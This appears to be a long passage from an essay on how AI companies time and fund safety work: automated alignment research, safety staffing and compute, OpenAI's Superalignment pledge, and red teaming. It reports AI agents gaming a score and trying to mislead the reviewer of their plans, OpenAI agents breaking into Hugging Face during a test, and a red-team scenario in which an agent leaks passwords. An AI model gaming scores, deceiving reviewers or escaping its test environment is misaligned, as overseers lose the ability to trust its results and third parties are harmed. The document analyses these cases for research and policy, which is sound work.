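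Commitments of this kind also suit some problems better than others. A company can test whether a model is able to break into a network, but it is much harder to establish whether the model would do so when nobody was watching. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that developers cannot safely place an advanced system where it could do serious harm to see what happens. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean. When the "if" in a commitment depends on such a judgement, the commitment binds the company much less.

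### Leaving the work to AI researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, so researchers must choose how to spend their time. If AI systems can soon do the research, a company might sensibly leave some problems until then. Anthropic presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI contributes more to building its successors.

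The best evidence comes from an experiment at Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small, freely available models.

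For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method and write it up as a short paper before seeing any results. A second AI system read the code and rejected it if the method used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, a separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it to a forum where the others could build on it.

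The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, across three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80 percent of the gap on one test and 20 percent on another counts as 40 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50. A method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

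The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods closed 96 percent of the gap on reward hacking and 82 percent on deception, but only 26 percent on sycophancy, the lowest of the ten. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly persisted in longer conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool that puts a model in adversarial situations.

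For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raises it. An agent costs about $4 an hour in usage fees, against $150 for a researcher, but the total costs are closer. Five agents cost about $130 for 6.4 hours and $960 for a full 48 hours, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. Neither figure for the agents includes the cost of the chips used to train the models.

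Another trial was closer to the work a frontier company would want done. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on Petri audits, and the final result was also measured with Petri audits. The result covers ten failures, so it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's training.

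A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the system that reviewed their plans. None of the methods reported as winners came from a cheating attempt. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and according to the study, a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

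All of this depended on people having already turned each failure into tests. If a failure is new, or too rare in weaker models for anyone to have measured it, an agent has no test to improve against, so someone has to build one early. Even where tests exist, harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, so each experiment will take longer and progress on safety may fall behind progress on capability.

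Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, raise a deeper objection to handing the whole field over to AI agents. Much alignment research consists of tasks on which human judgement is systematically unreliable, such as deciding what a test result implies about a model's behaviour elsewhere. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same things, so fifty favourable studies may provide little more evidence than one. The agents could therefore produce a persuasive assessment that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of them meant to deceive anyone. Physicists can tolerate errors like this because later experiments expose them, but an AI company might discover the error only after deploying the model.

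Chen and colleagues agree, and chose problems where a test rather than human judgment determines whether a fix works. Their results support leaving well-measured failures for later AI systems to fix, but offer little support for leaving it to those systems to work out what to measure.

### Which kinds of work have to come first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers when to work on risks that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. His reasoning applies to smaller dangers too. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the less clearly people understand it, so an hour of work close to the event is usually better aimed than an hour spent decades before.

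Other considerations favour an early start. It is easier to set a direction before people have invested in the wrong one. Training oneself and recruiting others early bring benefits in all the years that follow. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before, so people who join later can't do all the steps at once. Ord concluded that the next decade should go more to setting direction, building skill and growing the field, with more of the research on specific risks coming later.

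The twelve years since then fit this fairly well. Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition of reward hacking is still useful. The techniques in Chen and colleagues' experiment are much newer. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' proposals followed a method published in 2023. On power seeking, 95 percent used a family of training methods whose most popular member also dates from 2023. A company that tried to perfect a cure for sycophancy in 2016 would have lacked the tools its successors found most useful. Describing the problem and building tests for it would have stayed useful for longer.

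Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) adds a reason to favour problems that might arrive soon, even if they probably won't. Nobody knows when the danger will come, but more people will work on the problem as time passes, and an extra hour of work is worth less when others have already done a lot. Work done now therefore matters more if the danger comes early, before later researchers have had a chance to deal with it.

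Preparing for a danger to arrive early can be worth more than preparing for it to arrive late, even if early arrival is less likely, because less work will have been done by then. Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of arriving in two years, after 100 researcher-years of work on it, and a 90 percent chance of arriving in ten years, after 10,000. Suppose also that the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total. A year aimed at early arrival is then worth 0.1 ÷ 100, or 0.001, and a year aimed at late arrival is worth 0.9 ÷ 10,000, or 0.00009. Preparing for early arrival is about eleven times as valuable.

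Cheap AI labour would strengthen Cotton-Barratt's argument, because it would greatly increase the amount of work done on problems that arrive late. A company that expects automated researchers therefore has good reason to postpone distant problems and put its own people on those that may arrive before the automated researchers are good enough. It also can't count on automated researchers to speed up work whose steps must be done in sequence, since a month-long experiment takes a month however many agents are available.

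### A rule for starting now

A simple rule illustrates how these disagreements fit together, though real decisions have more parts. Early work on a safeguard costs c and has probability s of producing a usable one. Building the safeguard later costs kc, where k is the later cost as a fraction of today's. If the company waits, there is also a probability p that the problem arrives before the safeguard is ready, causing a loss L.

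The expected cost of waiting is kc + pL. A company that starts now pays c for certain. If the early work fails, which happens with probability 1 − s, the company is back where it would have been and faces the cost of waiting as well. Starting now is cheaper on average when

c < s(kc + pL).

Suppose c = 10 and L = 500, both in millions of dollars, with k = 0.2 and s = 0.3. If p = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.3 × (2 + 50) = 15.6, which is more than 10, so the company should start. If p = 0.02, it is 0.3 × (2 + 10) = 3.6, so the company should wait. With these values, starting is the better choice when p is above about 6.3 percent. A company can have good reason to begin work on a problem that it thinks is very unlikely to arrive in time to matter, even if the work will probably fail.

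The people in this debate would put different numbers into the rule. The values below are invented to show the effect of each argument.

| Argument | Inputs changed from the first example | Right-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: nobody can rule out early arrival | None (p = 0.1) | 15.6 | Start |
| Karnofsky: tests will show when the danger is near, and it is still far off | p = 0.02 | 3.6 | Wait |
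| OpenAI: early failures are small and reversible | L = 50 | 2.1 | Wait |
| Ord: distant problems are hard to see clearly | s = 0.1 | 5.2 | Wait |
| Chen and colleagues: AI labour will be far cheaper | k = 0.02 | 15.1 | Start |
| Bowkis and colleagues: late AI work may contain errors that nobody notices | p = 0.02, plus a 0.05 chance that the late safeguard fails unnoticed | 11.1 | Start |

The cost of later labour matters least. Even if AI researchers worked for nothing, the right-hand side in the first example would fall only from 15.6 to 15. When a possible loss is this much larger than the cost of the work, the case for leaving the work to AI researchers depends on whether they will be ready before the problem arises and whether people can tell if their work is sound.

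OpenAI and Robinson disagree mainly about L, the loss from a failure. If L is 50, waiting is the better choice even when the problem has an even chance of arriving first, since 0.3 × (2 + 25) is only 8.1. Robinson claims that failures are growing, which would move L from 50 towards 500 or beyond. A company that was right to wait with a flattering chatbot would then be wrong to apply the same policy to agents that can break into other firms' computers.

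With an advance commitment, the decision depends entirely on p, which rises as the company's slack runs out. A company that chooses to wait should redo the calculation whenever its measurements change, and record the value of p at which it will start work on the problem.

If several problems pass the rule but the budget covers only some of them, the company can divide the right-hand side by c for each problem and start with the highest ratio. The ratio in the first example is 1.56. Suppose a set of test conversations costs 0.1, would cost the same later, has an even chance of being useful, and guards against a 10 percent chance of losing 5. Its ratio is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 0.1, or 3. Cheap tests for modest problems can therefore rank above ambitious safeguards for terrible ones, and they leave nearly all of the budget for the next item on the list.

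## Committing staff, computing power and responsibility

Such a ranking assumes that a safety budget exists and that someone has the authority to spend it. Frontier AI companies disclose little about either. In early 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked four of them how many people worked on safety. The companies declined to say, so the columnist had Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, estimate the number from public information.

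### How many people work on safety

Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent, according to a column republished by Mint. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who align models with human values, keep models secure or protect users' mental health.

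This method misses staff whose work leaves no public trace, but it may also overcount by including people such as fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's count of 119 "materially understates" the number of its staff whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply. Even if Glass.ai missed two of every three safety staff, the true share of employees working on safety would be about 10 percent. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most employees do other work, though the count is too rough to rank the companies.

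A small team can still achieve a lot. According to the same column, DeepMind had about 4,000 people, but a core group of about a dozen did most of its work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize. A small team is more worrying when it also lacks compute and influence.

Published research gives another rough measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) took 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work concerned safety. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. But the analysis gives a minor post the same weight as a major result, and Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company started writing more about its products. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so one extra post on safety would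 move its share in a typical year by about 17 percentage points.

Job advertisements show whom a company is trying to hire. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined roles open in early March 2026. Research of every kind made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31 percent at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety, and they caution that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which runs a job board, reports fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the preceding year and more at Google DeepMind.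 OpenAI's safety-relevant openings fell while safety's share of its publications was rising, so neither measure is a good substitute for a staff count from the company.

### How much compute goes to safety

Company accounts don't separate safety from other spending either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Anthropic has since drafted a prospectus for selling shares to the public. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the company gives no figure there for safety research, describes the returns on it as unclear, and says that it competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

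Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The share was 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of that $5.93 billion went to safety, the amount was about $360 million, or 4 percent of the total. That is close to the 5 percent that Gan assumed in his model. The estimate shows only the scale of the spending, because it applies the share from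 one week in July to the preceding six months and treats all internal use as research.

Safety staff cost much less than the compute they use. OpenAI has advertised a job researching biological and chemical risks at a base salary of up to $445,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment*. At that rate, Anthropic's 119 safety staff would cost about $26 million in base salary over six months, or about $220,000 each, while each would use about $3 million of compute. Shares and bonuses would raise the pay, and a higher headcount would lower the compute per person, but the gap is wide. A company that doubles its safety staff without giving them more chips may therefore get far less than twice the research.

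### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company admitted it had no solution and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to finding one. In Bazerman and Watkins's terms, OpenAI had recognised a threat and publicly given it priority, but still had to mobilise.

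Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes what went wrong, based on accounts from about six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's allocation never came close to 20 percent. Between budgets, researchers could request extra "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The vice president of research delivered the refusals, and the chief technology officer was involved in the decisions. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

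Five of the sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problems had existed from the beginning. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute, and he had no role in directing the team after that month.

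These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But when Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

OpenAI reads its promise differently. In a 2024 letter to US senators, the company said the commitment ran over several years, had always covered safety work across the company rather than a single team, and still stood. The original announcement partly supports this reading, because OpenAI said then that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI originally dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, whereas its letter referred to AI safety in general. That could include filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT, which is useful but would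 not help anyone control a superintelligence.

The amount was unclear too. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. The phrase "secured to date" also tied the promise to what OpenAI had in July 2023, while its total kept growing. If the total tripled every year, 20 percent of the initial amount would be 6.7 percent of the total after one year and 2.2 percent after two. Tripling is a reasonable assumption, since Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending has recently grown threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. With fourfold growth, the figures would be 5 and 1.25 percent.

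The table compares several readings, assuming the total triples on each anniversary. "Initial amount" means a year's use of the compute the company had at the start.

| Reading of the pledge | Share of total in year 1 (%) | Year 2 (%) | Year 3 (%) | Year 4 (%) | Share of all compute over four years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of each year's total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 percent of the initial amount, every year | 20 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2 |
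| 5 percent of the initial amount, every year | 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 percent of the initial amount for three years, then 14 percent | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the promise meant a fifth of OpenAI's compute, it would have amounted to 40 times as much over the four years as under either of the last two readings.

The ambiguity also makes it hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. If its compute was tripling every year at a steady rate, it had about two and a half times as much when it disbanded the team as when it made the promise. Twenty percent of the initial amount would then have been 8 percent of the total, well above the New Yorker's range, but 5 percent of the initial amount would have been 2 percent, which is within it. A promise does little for preparation if the company can keep it while the team doing the work runs short of chips.

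### What a checkable pledge has to state

A pledge should address each of these difficulties in advance, beginning with the unit it uses to measure computing power. If a company promises a number of chips, it can hand over its oldest ones. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a public disclosure that avoids this. A company would record the hours each chip runs, convert them into hours on a standard chip such as Nvidia's H100, and publish the conversion rates.

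A percentage also needs a stated denominator. Dean and Larsen give an invented example in which a company spends 64 percent of its compute on research that improves capabilities, 4 percent on other research and 4 percent on automated monitors that look for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other research is safety work, the company could truthfully say that safety gets 4 percent of its compute, 6 percent of its research compute, or 8 percent of its compute if it counts the monitors as safety. Leaving idle chips out of the total would raise the 4 and 8 percent figures without any additional safety work.

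The company must also define what counts as safety work. Many projects, such as improving instruction-following, make a model both safer and more capable. Suppose 6 percent of research compute goes to work that only improves safety and another 10 percent to work that helps safety and capability equally. The safety share is 6 percent under Anthropic's convention, which excludes the mixed work, 11 percent if the company splits the mixed work evenly, and 16 percent if it counts all of it as safety. Dean and Larsen would count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work. This rule would understate safety research but make it harder for a company to relabel its ordinary research as safety work.

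Specifying a period in the pledge prevents the company from postponing everything until the final year. Dean and Larsen suggest disclosure every two weeks, although a quarterly minimum would fit better with the budgets that Kahn describes and let researchers plan longer experiments. The pledge also needs a named person to decide which projects receive the compute. Without one, a company can count whatever it was already doing toward a promise to "safety across the company".

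Finally, the pledge should state who may refuse a request and what happens afterwards, because an executive with a model to ship will often have a good reason to put the request off. A usable promise might read: "In every calendar quarter, safety research as defined here will receive at least 8 percent of the company's total compute, measured in H100-equivalent hours. The head of safety allocates it. Only the chief executive may refuse a request within that allocation, in writing and within five working days, and the board receives every refusal." The 8 percent is arbitrary, but a researcher with this promise in writing would know by the end of the first quarter whether the company was keeping it.

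Dean and Larsen want an outside auditor to check a company's compute figures. They also want an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company has classed as unrelated to capabilities. Companies would publish the results where false reporting carries penalties, such as in their financial disclosures. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to game, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the audit could verify a large cut in capability research but not a safety share of 4 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, including compute allocation, and a plan for independent evaluators working inside the company to monitor them.

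### A third of the research budget

The pledge's form doesn't determine its size. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, a third of the $5.93 billion would have been nearly $2 billion in half a year, about five and a half times the rough estimate of its spending on safety compute.

How much extra compute safety needs depends on where it comes from. Gan's starting allocation gives capability research 50 percent of all compute, safety 5 percent and customers 45 percent. If the extra compute comes from capability research, safety needs about 18 percent of all compute to have a third of the research total. Capability research then falls to about 37 percent and, under Gan's square-root assumption, proceeds about 14 percent more slowly. If the company takes the compute from customers instead,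 safety needs 25 percent, because the research total grows, and the customers' share falls to 25 percent.

In Gan's analysis, whether safety compute should come from capability research or from serving customers depends on how much customers would gain from finishing the most capable model sooner, and on how much compute capability research already has. When its share is large, losing a few chips delays it less. At his baseline setting, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers once research's share exceeds 64 percent. He calculates that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests that capability research should give up the compute. But that figure includes free users and internal work, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

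One advantage of the one-third proposal is that the commitment grows with the company's research budget, which avoids the main defect of the Superalignment pledge. A fraction that applied to every company would also put similar pressure on rivals. Gan's simulations give some support to fixing a share before anyone knows exactly how well safety research will work. In the ten cases where safety work did not also advance capability, the chance of catastrophe under a well-chosen fixed share was within 0.28 percentage points of the chance under the best fixed share chosen with full knowledge.

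The case for a third in particular is weaker. A constant fraction spreads safety work evenly over time, but in Gan's model it works better to do more of it early. In his main scenario, which assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe without extra safety work, a constant safety share of about 15 percent lowers that chance to 58 percent. Using more of the compute early lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. The numbers come from an invented scenario, but the reason for doing more of the work early doesn't depend on them.

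A fixed fraction also doesn't determine which problems a company should prepare for. OpenAI could have spent a third of its budget on controlling superintelligence and still released the flattering version of GPT-4o without testing it for sycophancy. A company going from 6 percent to a third within a year would probably struggle to find enough good projects and people, and would be tempted to relabel existing work as safety. For companies whose safety share is below 10 percent, the proposal makes more sense as a direction than as an exact target. A company could address much of the objection by raising the share in stages to fund projects from a published list of unfunded work.

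### One safety team or many

Even a generous budget needs people with the authority to use it, and companies disagree about where in the organisation those people should work. OpenAI's Preparedness team judged whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. On 17 August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report, which the Financial Times has not withdrawn. A spokesperson told The Next Web, Constantin's publication, that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat received the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

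According to both accounts, senior staff had taken responsibility for separate kinds of danger. Constantin concluded that no single team now oversaw all of them, but OpenAI's later statement suggests that Jain might. Whether she does depends on details missing from the statement, such as whether she controls a compute budget and can delay a launch. She would also need someone to look for dangers that span more than one category, such as an agent that uses hacking skills to obtain restricted biological data.

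The dispute attracted attention partly because OpenAI had closed safety-related teams before. Its Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company transferred that team's seven employees elsewhere in early 2026, and Calcalist lists an AGI readiness team among the others OpenAI had closed. Each move can interrupt long projects, and colleagues have to learn again whom to warn about a problem, though the researchers keep their knowledge and the new arrangement may be better.

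The best argument for a central safety team is that it can work on problems that no product manager needs solved this year. Its members can develop rare skills together, see risks across several products, and judge a launch without reporting to the person who wants to launch. A company can also count and fund them separately. In an emergency, the company can lend the team more people, as Anthropic did when it reassigned 150 engineers in 2026, but newcomers are more useful if the team already knows what needs doing.

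A central team is failing when its papers never change a release, when it hears about new models too late to test them properly, or when it depends on one well-connected leader for resources. Superalignment depended on a leader in this way, and people inside OpenAI could see that its requests were being refused months before the team closed. A rising number of refusals would have been a useful warning to the board. Other employees may also treat safety as the central team's job and stop looking for problems in their own work.

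Spreading responsibility lets safety staff work alongside the people who build the models, so they understand the systems, hear about changes early and can fix a fault without first persuading another department. After OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, it moved the researchers into its main research organisation. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw a case for this over keeping them in a separate team, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The sycophancy episode also supports integration, because OpenAI had never made its related research part of its release process.

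Anthropic told the Bloomberg columnist that safety runs through all its key teams and is "not siloed into one function". If so, an outside count of people with safety in their job titles will miss much of the work. The claim is hard to check, because any company can make it whether its engineers spend two days a week on safeguards or two hours a year. Anthropic could support it by publishing how much staff time goes to named safety tasks, as it published its 6 percent figure for research compute.

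Elon Musk has taken the idea further by saying that safety is everyone's job at xAI. This could work for ordinary care, such as checking one's own code, and it rightly gives engineers no excuse to leave safety to another department. It works poorly for a task that takes six people a year and helps no particular product, such as building a better sandbox. When everyone is responsible for such a task, each team can reasonably assume that another has started it, much as the students in Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment waited for someone else to react. xAI would need to show who is in charge of these tasks and what compute those people have.

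Distributed responsibility is failing when managers can't name the owner of a particular danger, or when the owner's safety work disappears from the schedule before every launch. Another sign is that the managers who decide safety staff's pay and promotion have targets only for releases. A company can also pick a danger that spans two teams and ask each team separately who would respond. If each names the other, nobody is preparing for it.

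Most large companies will need both arrangements, because building a safeguard and deciding whether it is good enough are jobs for people in different parts of the organisation. For a new agent, engineers on the product team might build the monitoring, while a central group sets the test it must pass and can delay the release if it fails. The central group might also hold compute in reserve for problems that don't belong to any product, and the product team should not be able to take that compute back when a deadline approaches. The central group should have to explain in writing why it is holding up a release, so that it can't block work merely by being slow.

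## Using red teams to look for problems early

A central group that can delay a release needs someone to find problems that would justify a delay. Red teams look for problems that the designers of evaluations didn't think to measure. Armies and intelligence agencies used red teams long before AI companies did.

### An office for disagreeing

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence directorate, AMAN, had not foreseen the attack. The next year AMAN created a department to contradict the assessments of other intelligence branches, according to Al Majalla. Kuperwasser, who ran AMAN's research division until 2006, describes this devil's-advocate office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected. The officers sent their memos straight to the director and all major decision makers, and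 they also wrote papers about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely.

Within one week in September 2023, the head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit argued four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, twice in notes to military and political leaders and twice at intelligence meetings. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report of a letter the officer wrote that December describing these warnings. Israel's leaders continued to believe that Hamas wanted quiet, and Hamas attacked on 7 October.

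The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* notes that the office had shrunk to a handful of people. Al Majalla suggests a deeper reason for its weakness. An office that must always contradict a good intelligence service will usually be wrong, so people stop listening. They have some justification. If a colleague would object whatever the evidence, the objection itself carries no information, though the reasons behind it might. For the same reason, one correct warning from such an office is weak evidence of special foresight.

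After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, William Colby, then head of American intelligence, proposed a similar system for challenging analysis. The agencies never put it into practice, but Marchio thinks the attempt helped lead to the Red Cell, which American intelligence created after the September 2001 attacks (*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*).

The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written to advise the Pentagon, uses "red team" broadly to cover groups that play an enemy, groups that criticise plans, and boards that offer independent judgement. One of the longest-lived red teams began in the early 1970s, when the US Navy assigned people to find ways the Soviet Union might threaten its missile submarines. The team had steady funding and access to the details of the submarines, and it answered to a senior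 official who was outside the submarine programme's management and could order corrections.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists have tested whether people respond differently to an objector who is only playing a part. The lead researcher describes two such experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive, though the experimenters had scripted the messages each participant saw. Everyone started by favouring a low award. Some participants then read arguments for a high award from a sincere dissenter, while others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

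Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether devil's advocates are less effective because people discount arguments the speaker may not believe. Groups working on a management problem heard the same arguments from either a sincere dissenter or one of three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her script, and one known to agree with it. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates, including the one who believed what she was saying. Being asked to object was apparently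 enough to make the dissent less useful, possibly because nobody can hope to change the mind of a person who is performing a role.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002), a study of 201 employees and managers, also found that groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their favourite option. Appointing a devil's advocate helped less. It may still be better than nothing, since *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) reports that earlier research found it improved group performance compared with methods without conflict.

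These experiments measured thoughts, solutions and searches for information during short exercises, so they can't show how often a red team prevents a disaster. Intelligence agencies haven't supplied that evidence either. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the agencies increasingly use formal methods for challenging analysis without systematically checking whether they work.

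How much a red team's sincerity matters to an AI company depends on what the team is examining. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the transcript is just as alarming whether or not the tester expected to succeed. But a tester who attacks the company's plans usually has only an argument to offer, so for that work the company should look for people who already doubt the plans.

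### Running a red team at an AI company

Suppose a company plans to release an agent that repairs customers' software. The launch plan assumes that if the agent does something dangerous, an automated monitor will alert an engineer, who will shut the agent down within 30 minutes. A red team could attack the agent, test that assumption, or do both.

A red team needs a definite threat to look for. Members of the Defense Science Board's task force said that they had rarely received a clear objective when they served on red teams themselves. "Get the agent to send a customer's passwords to an outside address" is clear enough. To test the company's plan for responding to that threat, the team might trigger a realistic alert at three on a Sunday morning and time the response. Employees know which worries nobody has followed up, but they share the company's blind spots, so outside testers should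 choose at least one of the threats.

The choice of red team members depends on the threat. Attacking the agent takes skilled hackers, while testing a chatbot that people consult about their lives might take clinicians. Testing plans takes people who have run launches and seen them go wrong. Internal testers understand the systems and can start immediately, but their next promotion may depend on the manager whose release they are criticising. External testers are more independent, though a firm that wants another contract also has a reason to soften its criticism. The Defense Science Board lists guessing what the sponsor really wants among the typical causes of red team failure.

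The company then decides what the testers may see and for how long. It needs to have the model tested with its safeguards off, as AISI did in its Zero Energy test, to measure what the model could do if someone got round them. It also needs tests with the safeguards on, to measure what an ordinary customer could make the model do. The test environment needs to be properly sealed, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. People who test plans need staff rotas, budgets and meeting minutes. Companies will show these to employees more readily than to outsiders, so employees usually end up testing the plans unless the company makes an effort to involve outsiders.

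A useful record of a finding includes the model version, what the testers did, how many times they tried and how often it worked. It also includes the failed attempts, because nobody can estimate a success rate without them. If the finding is about a plan, the record should include the assumption being challenged and the evidence against it. External testers should keep their own copy so that nobody can soften the wording later. They should also agree in advance what they may publish, because a red team can lose the trust of the people it advises after a leak.

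Finally, someone has to respond to each of the red team's findings. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) describes the author's experience on the red team at US Central Command. In 2013, the command's planners assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Gerber's team challenged both assumptions. The planners accepted that the team might be right, but nobody required them to present the alternatives to the commanders, and they had no incentive to complicate their plans. The Afghan government fell in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

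Gerber would require planners to present such findings to commanders and to explain in writing why they set any aside. At the AI company, the engineer responsible for the agent's isolation would respond to the finding about passwords, and the executive who approved the launch plan would respond to the one about Sunday mornings. External testers should see the responses and be able to repeat their attack on the fixed version.

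### What a clean result proves

If the red team finds nothing, the company learns less than it might think. Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, and call it the 95 percent upper bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is

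p ≈ 3/n.

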